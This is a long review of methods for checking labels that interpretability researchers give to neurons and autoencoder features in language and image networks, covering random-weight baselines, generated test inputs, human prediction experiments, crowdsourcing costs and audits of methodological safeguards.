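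Before researchers can count errors, they have to decide what a label covers. It is unclear, for example, whether a neuron labeled "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" should fire on question marks. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "pizza and related food items", which could include cheese or all Italian food. Huang and colleagues suggest that labels might be better written in a programming language. A short program would settle the doubtful cases, but it would also have to capture the right concept, as the stand-ins for DNA and base64 showed.

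### Scores for networks with random weights

A high score is more impressive if labels for a null model with random weights score poorly. Bricken et al. and Heap et al. both trained autoencoders on such models and reached apparently opposite conclusions.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Heap and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A language model with one layer | Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters |
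| How they randomised it | They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix. | They drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the old ones, or used the weights from before training. |
| What the autoencoder learned from | The activations of 512 feed-forward neurons | The residual stream, at several depths |
| How they judged the features | They inspected the features themselves. | They sampled 100 features per autoencoder and scored the labels automatically, mainly by fuzzing. |
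| Finding | Many features responded to a single token, and the others made little sense. | In the larger models, scores were similar for trained and random weights. |

Heap and colleagues also gave a trained network inputs that should contain no consistent structure. A language model normally represents each token with a fixed vector, called an embedding. They replaced this vector with new random noise every time the token appeared. Fuzzing scores fell to about chance. The test can therefore detect when this structure is missing, but randomizing the weights alone does not remove it.

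One possible reason is that the inputs already have a structure that autoencoders can find. Suppose each input vector $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum of a few concepts, so that $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero and the columns of $D$ are the concepts' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$$

This is a sum of the same few concepts in new directions, and an autoencoder may be able to recover them. A real network also contains steps that are not matrix multiplications. In experiments with artificial data, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can make their inputs look even sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

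The two studies mostly agree if single-token features account for the high scores. A feature that fires only on "file" is easy to label, and the label will predict its activations almost perfectly even if the network has learned nothing about files. Bricken and colleagues saw many such features in their shuffled model but were looking for richer ones.

Heap and colleagues have some direct evidence for this explanation. For each feature, they measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens in its top examples. The measure is the entropy, $-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$, where $p_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $t$. It is 0 for a feature that fires only on "October" and about 3.6 for one that fires equally on the names of all twelve months. In trained networks, the average entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts.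 In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise.

Network size probably matters as well. Heap and colleagues found a wider gap between trained and random weights in their small models, and say that automatic scores also distinguished the two in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model. The choice of layer may have contributed, since the residual stream carries each token's embedding forward, which makes single tokens easy to recover.

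Researchers could test these explanations by swapping the methods. Blinded raters could judge features from the random Pythia models, and a language model could apply fuzzing to the shuffled one-layer model. They should report single-token features separately in both tests. They could also compare each label with a lookup table that stores the unit's average activation for every token, a baseline that Atkinson and Feucht say OpenAI used for its neurons. A label that predicts no better than the table captures nothing beyond the unit's response to particular tokens.

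Heap and colleagues' result undermines the use of a high average score as evidence that an autoencoder has found what a network learned in training. It doesn't refute individual labels, since "the word 'file'" can be correct in a trained or a randomly initialized network. Heap and colleagues also do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained networks.

### Generating inputs to test a label

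Existing text or images may not include the cases that would refute a label, so some researchers generate new ones. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests labels for neurons near the end of image classifiers. It groups the 20 images that activate a neuron most by similarity and chooses up to two concepts for each group from a fixed list. It then uses an image generator to make pictures of each concept and records the share that activate the neuron strongly, called the activation rate.

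In one network, the top images for neuron 162 suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26% for the beards and 98% for the coat, so the beard label failed the test even though it had seemed to fit. In another network, ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86% for concepts from the new method and 58% for those from CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method in the comparison.

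Selection may explain part of that gap. Ji and colleagues keep only neurons whose strong activations stand out clearly from their typical ones, and discard concepts that fail on the generated pictures. If the 86% covers only the neurons and concepts that survived, while the 58% covers everything CLIP-Dissect proposed, the comparison favours the new method. A fair test would use the same neurons for both methods and a fresh set of pictures for the final score.

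The activation rate is a form of precision, since it measures how often inputs that fit the label activate the neuron. It does not measure recall, so pictures of curly coats would not reveal whether neuron 162 also fired on woolly jumpers. Most of those pictures probably show dogs, so the neuron might respond to certain breeds and not to the coat. Pictures of the same breeds with their coats clipped would help separate these possibilities.

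A label can have a respectable activation rate on generated pictures of one concept, which is a much easier test, and still predict responses to ordinary images badly. The project page for *Beyond Top Activations* reports an average correlation of 0.19 between labels from CLIP-Dissect and the activations of late neurons in ResNet-50. The best method reached 0.24 for those neurons and 0.30 in a vision transformer. These correlations depend on weak as well as strong activations, on recall as well as precision, and on how well a second network judged which images fit each label.

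Neuroscientists have the same problem with living neurons. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in macaque visual areas V1 and V4. They used digital twins, which are networks trained on recordings from real neurons to predict those neurons' responses. For each neuron, they used the twin to select the 15 most activating and 15 least activating of 1.2 million images. A language model then generated a hypothesis from captions of these images, such as that the neuron prefers a particular combination of shape, colour and texture. An image generator produced new pictures to match the hypothesis.

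In the twin, the pictures drove 96.1% of 205 V4 neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Random images did so for about 10%. The researchers also predicted what would suppress each neuron, and pictures based on those predictions drove 97.6% of V4 neurons below the 5th percentile. This is useful because tests of labels seldom cover inputs that lower a unit's activation. In V1, where neurons respond to simpler patterns such as edges, suppression worked for only 56% of neurons.

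No monkey saw the generated pictures. The same twin was used to select the original images and to score the new ones, so any mistake it makes about a neuron could affect both steps. The result shows that short descriptions capture much of what drives the twin, but recordings from the animal would be needed to show whether they also capture what drives its neurons. Random images are also an easy comparison. Pictures generated from another neuron's description would test whether each description is specific to its neuron or whether any bright, detailed texture would produce a similar response.

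Generated text can expose poor labels for features in language models. EleutherAI had a language model write ten sentences for each of 300 labels, and for a significant share of the labels, the sentences did not activate the feature. Either the labels left out an important part of the context or the model wrote poor examples. An overly broad label could also pass the test. If a feature responds only to "don't stop" but its label is "stop", the model might write only sentences that contain "don't stop".

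To look for a label's weaknesses, a generator needs to write examples close to the label's boundary. For the months neuron, these include unusual examples that fit the label, such as "Sept." and "the Ides of March", and examples that fall just outside it, such as "Tuesday" and "you may leave". OpenAI similarly had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise labels based on the neuron's activations. This raised the scores, but labels revised this way need testing on fresh inputs.

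### Correct predictions and what the network uses

A label can predict a unit's activations without describing anything the network does with them. Huang and colleagues tested for this by copying activations from one prompt to another. A model that reads "The year after 2023 is" should continue with "2024". They replaced a neuron's activation on this prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer "2001".

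They ran such tests on groups of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times and places. For each task, they replaced the activations of three groups: the neurons with the highest label scores, an equal number of random neurons, and the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept. The neurons chosen by label changed the answer about as often as the random ones. Numbers were the only exception, and even there the neurons chosen by activation had a far larger effect.

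The neurons chosen by activation had an advantage, because the researchers selected them using the test sentences. Their success still shows that neurons with the right effect existed and that the labels mostly failed to identify them. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. Another task might reveal such an effect, but each failure makes it less likely that the labels describe what the neurons do.

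A feature can also have a clear effect on a model's output even though no label predicts when it fires. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's language model Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. Its label had a detection score of only 0.6, since the text that activates it has no simple theme. To score effects like this, they strengthen a feature while the model writes, then measure how much the resulting text raises the probability that another language model assigns to the label. Features with lower fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so a good label for a feature's inputs does not imply a good label for its effects.

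OpenAI's ablation scoring comes closer to combining the two. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, researchers replace a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measure how far the model's output moves. They compare this with the movement when every activation is replaced by the neuron's average:

$$1 - \frac{\text{change in output with simulated activations}}{\text{change in output with average activations}}$$

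An ablation score of 1 means the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 means they are no better than a constant. Errors therefore count for more when they affect the output. OpenAI mostly used correlation because it took less computation and seemed a reasonable substitute. Even a perfect ablation score would not distinguish between labels that always fit the same inputs, such as "doctor" and "male" in the translation example of Lee and colleagues.

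More generally, a test supports a label only for the kind of input it used. "Song meanings" might predict the activations of BERT's neuron 221 very well on new Quora questions and fail on Wikipedia. OpenAI warns that even its high-scoring labels could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation, not the mechanism behind it. A researcher who tests the months neuron on fresh news articles can claim that the label predicts when the neuron fires in news. To claim the same for novels, she has to test it on novels. To claim that the model uses the neuron to process months, she has to change the neuron's activation and measure the effect on the model's output.

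## Testing whether people can predict what a unit does

When a label fails a held-out test, its author may have misunderstood the unit, or understood it but chosen the wrong words. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the label and testing whether someone who has studied a unit's examples can predict its response to new inputs. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) argues for this approach on the philosophical ground that nobody can state necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday concepts. It therefore treats interpretability as something to measure in people rather than define.

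The usual experiment is a forced-choice task. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. She also sees two new images, one from each end of the unit's range, and picks the one she thinks activates the unit more. The network's activations determine the right answer, so nobody has to name the unit or say whether it seems interpretable. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so 80% accuracy corresponds to knowing the answer 60% of the time and guessing the rest.

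### Photographs and synthetic images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used this task to test synthetic images. A program makes each one by starting with an image, such as random noise, and adjusting its pixels until it strongly activates the unit. Supporters claimed that these images capture what a unit responds to more precisely than photographs do, because they are not limited to scenes that exist. If so, people who see them should predict the unit's responses better than people who see photographs. The researchers included photographs only as a simple baseline.

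The prediction failed when ten participants judged units from GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They were right 92% of the time with photographs that drew the unit's strongest responses, 82% with synthetic images, and close to chance with no examples. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 91% to 72%.

Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly chosen units with units that looked especially easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that hand-picking is a minor concern. The comparison is a weak test of cherry-picking because it involved only ten people, and because participants averaged 92% correct with photographs, which left little room to do better on hand-picked units.

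### Covering part of an image

Photographs could still be a poor guide to what causes a unit to respond. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not show which of the two matters. A synthetic image containing only eyes would seem to show that the eyes matter. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, reasoned that if synthetic images reveal causes, people who see them should be better at predicting how covering part of a picture changes a unit's response.

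In each trial, participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activates the unit. Each copy had a square patch over a different area, one placed where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants picked the copy that they thought activated the unit more. The researchers recruited 323 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks. For each of five conditions, they analysed the responses of 50 people who had passed the quality checks. Two of the authors also did the task.

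| Examples shown | Crowdworkers | Two authors |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Synthetic images helped more than having no examples, but the hypothesis that they would help more than photographs failed again. People who saw no examples still scored 60%, often because they could tell which patch hid something that looked important. A program that always picked the copy whose hidden area had less pixel variation scored 63% without using any information about the unit. People who saw the examples scored only about four percentage points higher than this program.

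The experiment shows that it would be misleading to compare 67% with a chance level of 50%. It does not show that people can never learn causes from examples, because a square of fixed size can't cover an eye precisely, and participants tended to do better when the two patches had very different effects.

### Larger networks and harder pairs

By 2023, image networks had become much larger, and there were reasons to expect their units to be easier to understand. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and a network with more units has less need to store several concepts in each. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this expectation on nine networks, including GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) and ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400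 million.

More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 randomly chosen units, and 76,000 of those responses passed every quality check. When the examples were photographs, accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, so the hypothesis that scale improves interpretability failed. In every network, people were more accurate with photographs than with synthetic images.

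The 80% accuracy came from an easy test, because the new images were from the extreme ends of each unit's range. For the hypothetical months neuron, an equally easy pair might be "in early October" and a sentence about cheese. Someone who wrongly thought the neuron responded to dates or to news would still choose correctly. A harder pair, such as "the March ruling" and "the Tuesday ruling", would expose the mistake.

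Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment for two networks with less extreme images, keeping the same examples. Accuracy fell sharply even with images around the 99th percentile of activation, and almost to chance when the examples were synthetic. Units that were easy to predict with extreme images were not reliably easy with less extreme ones, so a high score on extreme pairs is a poor guide to how well people understand a unit's ordinary behaviour.

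The harder pairs are a fair test even if a unit's weaker responses are to a different concept from the one in the examples, because the examples would then have left out part of what the unit does. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against a second concept on the grounds that each unit's activations form a single smooth peak, with no separate cluster of strong responses. But responses to two concepts can overlap, so a single peak doesn't rule out a second concept.

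### Replacing the participant with a program

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating examples, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two new images, and $s$ the average similarity between a new image and a set of examples. For each new image, the program calculates how much more it resembles the strong examples than the weak ones:

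$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

The estimated probability of a correct choice is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-))}}$$

and a unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs. The constant $\alpha$ sets how confident the program is. The researchers chose its value using 5% of the units that people had already judged.

The results supported the hypothesis that these scores would match people's accuracy. The correlation was 0.98 for network averages and 0.80 for individual units. Only about 30 people had judged each unit, so chance variation in their answers would have limited even a perfect method to a correlation of about 0.82 for individual units.

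The researchers then made predictions before collecting new data. In each of two networks, they selected the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The program predicted an accuracy of 99% for the first group and about 60% for the second. As predicted, 236 new participants found the first group easier than random units and the second group harder.

The program matches people closely even though it has no description of the unit and compares only how images look. This suggests that forced-choice accuracy mainly measures how alike a unit's extreme images are. People may do more than compare images, although the task doesn't require it.

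Zimmermann and colleagues also scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. GoogLeNet had the highest average score. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5, so the larger sample suggests that better performance may come with less interpretable units. In one network tracked through training, the score was above chance before training began, peaked after the first of 100 passes through the data, and then declined. A score above 50% therefore does not show that a unit has learned anything, as was also true of the fuzzing scores for random language models.

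### Comparing neurons with features

The earlier human experiments tested neurons and convolutional channels. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared neurons in two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, with features found by sparse autoencoders and similar methods. In three experiments, a total of 481 people recognised the common pattern in a feature's top images, and found it in new images, more reliably than they did for neurons. The advantage was larger in deeper layers.

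The choice of units also affected the comparison between networks. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16 when the researchers tested features but not when they tested neurons, perhaps because ResNet50 spreads its concepts over more neurons.

Zimmermann and colleagues got a different result with the automatic measure in 2024, finding no systematic difference between a layer's own units and the features from two kinds of autoencoder. They describe that analysis as exploratory, and it involved no human participants. For now, the human experiments are the stronger evidence, although they cover only two networks.

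### Choosing correctly by elimination

Participants can also find the right answer without learning anything about what activates a unit. If the weakly activating examples include several pictures of corn and one of the two new images shows corn, the other is probably correct. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which give little or no information about what the unit detects.

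Participants should then have scored 50% if the task measured only their understanding of what activates the unit. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Both results are too far above 50% to be due to chance.

In the 2023 experiment, accuracy was 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the order reverses, since ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. However, a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement. ResNet-50 gained 23 of the 40 points available, or 57.5%, and ViT-B/32 gained 26.4 of 46.4, or 57%. With this correction, which works like Cohen's kappa, the networks are practically tied. The new baselines show that a three-point difference in raw accuracy isn't enough to rank networks, but they don't show that ViT-B/32 is ahead.

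### Pointing at a feature and naming it

To keep people from answering by elimination, Colin and colleagues gave them two tasks. Participants first saw a synthetic image of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where it fires in those photographs. In the localisation task, they clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new photograph. In the naming task, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

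The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people, covering six vision transformers. Two were trained on photographs that people had sorted into classes. The other four are foundation models, which companies train on large collections of data for use in many tasks. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers took the three features that contributed most to the network's classification, after excluding those that fire very often. The features were therefore not a random sample, and the results describe only features that matter to the network's decisions.

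A click's score depends on the heatmap for the new photograph. If $p$ is the share of the heatmap with values no higher than the one at the click, and $p_\mu$ is the same share for the heatmap's average value, the score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on the strongest point of the heatmap scores 1, and a click on a point of average strength scores 0.5. Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but random clicks would average $0.75 - 0.5p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of the heatmap that is below average. That equals 0.5 only if half of the heatmap is below average. For a feature that fires in one small area, 70% of the heatmap might be below average, and random clicks would then average 0.40.

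The naming task is scored on plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description matches the most active parts of the nine photographs, as measured by a separate network that compares text with images. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature have an average plausibility of 0.19. Agreement is how similar people's descriptions of the same feature are. The table gives both naming scores and the median localisation score, which is a percentage.

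| Network | Training | Localisation | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (a smaller network) | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
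| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the older network of the same size, on both tasks. The order of CLIP and DINOv3 is uncertain because they are only 0.1 points apart on localisation. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, so it might have ranked first if the researchers had asked only for opinions. But people located those features least accurately and agreed least about what to call them.

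The best predictor of these scores was locality, or how concentrated a feature's activation is in a small part of the image. It correlated with localisation, plausibility and agreement at 0.91, 0.99 and 0.82. This makes sense, because a feature that fires on a wheel gives people something definite to point at and name. Random clicks tend to score lower on such features, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the result.

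The other predictor was how closely a network's similarity ratings match people's for broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. This measure's correlations with the three scores were 0.84 to 0.85 on one dataset, and 0.6 to 0.71 and not statistically significant on a second. Agreement with people on fine distinctions, such as between butterfly species, did not predict the scores.

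With only six networks, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.98. The small sample also weakens the paper's claim that interpretability is unrelated to performance. All six correlations with performance on image classification and segmentation (marking out the objects in a scene) were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. None was statistically significant, but they are at least as consistent with the correlation of about −0.5 obtained with the automatic measure across 835 networks as they are with zero.

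The naming task addresses the objection that people can choose the right image without being able to say what the unit detects. The two tasks ranked the networks similarly, but individual features could be easy to locate and hard to name, or the reverse. A name's plausibility depends on the nine most activating photographs, so "dogs" might score well for a feature that fires only on spaniels. The localisation task uses a new photograph, but participants always have to click somewhere, so they cannot report that the feature is absent.

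### The cost of asking people

A more complete test would have people check every image in a dataset against a label, then compare their judgements with the unit's activations. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*, estimated the cost at about $600 for one neuron and one label. That pays for three people to check each of 50,000 images at $0.004 per judgement.

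Most of that money would go on images unrelated to the label. The researchers save about 97% of it with importance sampling, which shows raters more of the images that affect the result most. A program called SigLIP estimates which images fit the label, and the researchers favour images where both this estimate and the neuron's activation are far from average. They then give less weight to the kinds of images they oversampled, so that the result still estimates the correlation for the full dataset.

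They also correct for raters' mistakes. In a trial with clear labels such as "lizard", crowdworkers were wrong 13% of the time. If only 1% of images show a lizard, most of the images that a single rater marks will be errors. The probability that a marked image really shows a lizard is

$$\frac{0.87 \times 0.01}{0.87 \times 0.01 + 0.13 \times 0.99} \approx 0.06$$

The probability rises to about 31% if two raters mark the image and 75% if three do. Using these probabilities, with SigLIP's estimate in place of the fixed 1%, cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about five.

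Together, the two methods reduce the cost to $0.72 per label, for 90 images and two raters. The researchers spent $720 to test 1,000 labels, which came from applying five labelling methods to 100 random neurons from each of two networks. They say that reaching similar accuracy with less efficient methods would have cost $108,000, or 150 times as much. Checking every image would have cost $600 per label, or $600,000 in total.

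The estimates differ from the true correlation by about 12% on average, or 16% without SigLIP's estimate in the second step. That is accurate enough to compare methods over 100 neurons, but not to distinguish two labels with similar scores. The best method's labels had an average correlation of only 0.19 with the neurons' activations. That method also used SigLIP to choose its labels, which might have given it an advantage, but it still came first when the researchers left SigLIP out of the second step.

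Researchers who want to compare whole networks can also save money by asking fewer questions about each unit. In a pilot with 80 neurons, Colin and colleagues found that the average for 60 of them was typically within 0.006 of the average for all 80. This overstates the saving, because the 60 were most of the 80. For 60 neurons drawn from thousands, the typical error would be about 0.013. Spreading the judgements over many units is still sensible when the aim is to describe a network, but it provides little information about any single unit.

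### Concepts that lay participants don't know

Most of these participants were not experts. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between lay people and people familiar with image networks, which supports using crowdworkers for the forced-choice task. But their study did not test experts in what the images show, such as birds or medical scans. A participant can match two pictures of the same rare bird without knowing the species, so forced choice may need little specialist knowledge. In the naming task, though, the same person might write "small brown bird" and score lower than an ornithologist, who could name the feature exactly.

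Checking labels raises the same difficulty, because a rater who doesn't know what a dunnock looks like can't mark the images that show one. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may favour simple labels over accurate specialist ones, and that no statistical correction can make up for the missing knowledge. They suggest recruiting subject experts for such labels. Experts cost more, but importance sampling would also limit the expense here, since each expert would need to judge only about 90 images per label.

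## How often these safeguards are used

A short search found no audit that takes a defined set of papers on neurons and features and counts how many use each safeguard. Without one, any percentage would be a guess. Studies that blinded their raters are singled out for that reason, so they provide little evidence about the many papers that didn't.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) have the best material for a count of how often these safeguards are used. For *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, they collected 199 records and classified the 138 studies left after removing duplicates and work outside their scope. They categorized the studies by the autoencoder's design, what researchers did with it and which language task they studied, but not by how researchers chose or rated features. They also warn that their counts don't establish how common anything is in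 the field.

Their standards of evidence do overlap with the safeguards. They call the evidence for a label weak if it rests only on selected activating examples, and moderate if the label predicts activations on unseen positive and negative examples. For stronger evidence, the label must be tested on difficult counterexamples and must not also fit similar features. They have released their register of studies, so somebody could add a column for each safeguard.

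Audits exist for explainable AI in general, which mostly explains a model's decisions rather than its single units. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched for papers containing terms such as "human-subject" and "end-user". Of the 237 relevant papers, 54% evaluated their explanations with people, or 0.7% of the explainable-AI literature. The 0.7% figure assumes that papers without the search terms contain no human evaluation, so the true share is probably higher.

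*Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (2025) analysed 607 papers that ran user studies. Most had no baseline for comparison and no placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no information about the model. Research on single units may well have similar gaps, but neither audit measured them.

### Fifteen papers compared

The table below covers fifteen influential or recent papers from 2017 to 2026 that label units, test labels or test what people learn from a unit's examples. They are not a random sample, and they probably make these safeguards look more common than they are, because papers that evaluate nothing were unlikely to be chosen.

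In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders in medical search, five medical experts read a unit's label and a passage and judged whether the unit would fire. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages (95% interval: 74% to 97%). The researchers drew the 30 units at random, but only from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores.

The other, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), looks for shortcuts that let an automatic scorer do well while ignoring the label, such as using the positions of the marked tokens in a snippet. Its authors preregistered two sets of follow-up experiments with decision rules, then added the outcomes without changing the rules.

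"Partly" means the study used an incomplete version of the safeguard. "Not reported" appears only where the study's design rules the safeguard out. A dash means no mention of the safeguard was found, which is weaker evidence because an appendix or code repository might contain one.

| Paper | Test fixed in advance | Random choice of units | Blinded raters | Agreement between raters | Held-out prediction |
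|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Network Dissection* (2017) | – | reported | – | partly | – |
| Borowski and colleagues (2020) | – | reported | – | – | reported |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) | – | reported | reported | partly | partly |
| Elhage and colleagues (2022) | – | reported | reported | partly | – |
| OpenAI (2023) | – | reported | – | – | reported |
| Bricken and colleagues (2023) | – | partly | reported | not reported | reported |
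| Huang and colleagues (2023) | – | partly | – | – | reported |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) | – | reported | – | – | reported |
| Marks and colleagues (2024) | – | reported | – | – | – |
| Templeton and colleagues (2024) | – | reported | – | – | reported |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gated autoencoders (2024) | – | reported | reported | not reported | – |
| *C²R* (2026) | – | reported | – | partly | reported |
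| Liu and colleagues (2026) | partly | – | partly | reported | – |
| *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) | – | partly | – | – | partly |
| *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) | partly | – | – | – | – |

Random choice is the most common safeguard, with ten clear cases. Two of those, *Network Dissection* and OpenAI's labelling of GPT-2, count because the researchers scored every unit rather than a selection. Held-out prediction has seven clear cases and blinding has four. No paper is clearly marked "reported" in more than two columns, and only Bricken and colleagues combine blinded raters with held-out prediction.

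A dash in the table matters less for the forced-choice experiments of Borowski and Zimmermann. The network's activations determine the right answer, so a participant who favours one network can't simply give it a higher score.

Reports of agreement between raters are rarer than studies with several raters. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had several raters, but only one for each feature, and Bricken and colleagues had only one rater. *Network Dissection*, Bolukbasi and colleagues, and Elhage and colleagues published figures that give some information about agreement, but no coefficient that corrects for chance. Only Liu and colleagues reported such a coefficient for human raters.

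The first column has the fewest entries. Liu and colleagues set their success thresholds and the number of rounds before evaluation, which prevents some adjustments but doesn't create a dated public record. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* preregistered only its follow-ups, in a file planned for release with the code. It marked other analyses as post hoc, including the discovery that training and test data overlapped in delphi, a common tool for scoring labels automatically. Readers can therefore tell which results the authors had committed to testing.

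### The audit of May 2026

The closest audit of research on the insides of networks looked at a different safeguard, which is stating the conditions under which an experiment would justify a causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers do this. For example, a researcher who ablates the months neuron, sees no change and concludes that the model doesn't use it is assuming that no other neuron compensates for its loss. Lin and Liu want papers to list such assumptions in a numbered section, with a test or at least a statement of what would count against them.

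One coder read ten papers that Lin and Liu had picked to cover several methods. None had a dedicated section on these assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them. None tested whether an assumption might be false, though three examined how sensitive their results were. Five papers used a good score on some measure, such as how monosemantic the features were, to support a causal claim without saying why the score supports it. Three more did so with caveats. The two that kept such scores separate from causal claims were both critiques of existing methods.

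Three of the ten papers are also in the table above: those by Bricken, Templeton and Huang and their colleagues. The coder recorded no falsifiability test for any of them. Huang and colleagues did test GPT-4's labels and found many of them wrong, but the coder was checking whether researchers tested the assumptions behind their own causal claims. A paper could pass this check with only a dozen cherry-picked units. The audit also contains at least one factual error. It lists Bricken and colleagues as studying GPT-2, but they studied a one-layer model.

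Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers. Neither saw the other's answers.

| What the coders judged | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of causal claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 |
| Whether the paper states its assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Whether it tests or stresses them | 77% | 0.52 |
| Whether a score stands in for the assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

The coders disagreed about stated assumptions for 13 of the 30 papers, mainly over whether an informal remark on limitations counts as partial disclosure. Krippendorff's alpha for this question was only 0.14. Differences in strictness lower alpha more than kappa, so one coder was probably more generous than the other. A score stands in for the assumptions in 19 papers if disagreements are settled strictly and in 26 if they are settled permissively. When another person recoded the 30 papers, kappa with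 the strict version was 0.08 for stated assumptions and 0.25 for whether a score stands in for them.

Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement between coders strengthens their case, because coders would not disagree if papers stated their assumptions plainly. This argument has some merit, but a vague coding rule would also produce low agreement. High agreement that the assumptions were missing would have supported their position too, so the agreement figures could hardly have counted against it.

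A larger problem is that the coders of the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract seldom reveals which sections a paper contains, yet Lin and Liu treat the absence of dedicated sections in all 30 as their most robust finding. The evidence for that absence comes from the ten papers whose main text the coder searched. Lin and Liu say that neither sample can show how common the omission is, and that their argument doesn't depend on its frequency.

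An audit of the safeguards for labels would avoid some of these difficulties, because whether raters knew where a unit came from is usually a plain fact, if the authors report it at all. But they report it in the methods section or an appendix, so coders would need the full texts. Coders would also need a random sample of papers to estimate a rate.

### Explanations for slow adoption

Labour is an obstacle to using some of the safeguards. A second rater doubles the rating time, and careful human checking is slow. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), human judges evaluated whole interpretability projects, including rerunning the code. They averaged 2.2 hours per task, and often took more than 3.35 hours when people had written the code. Labelling a neuron takes far less time, but a study may include hundreds of neurons.

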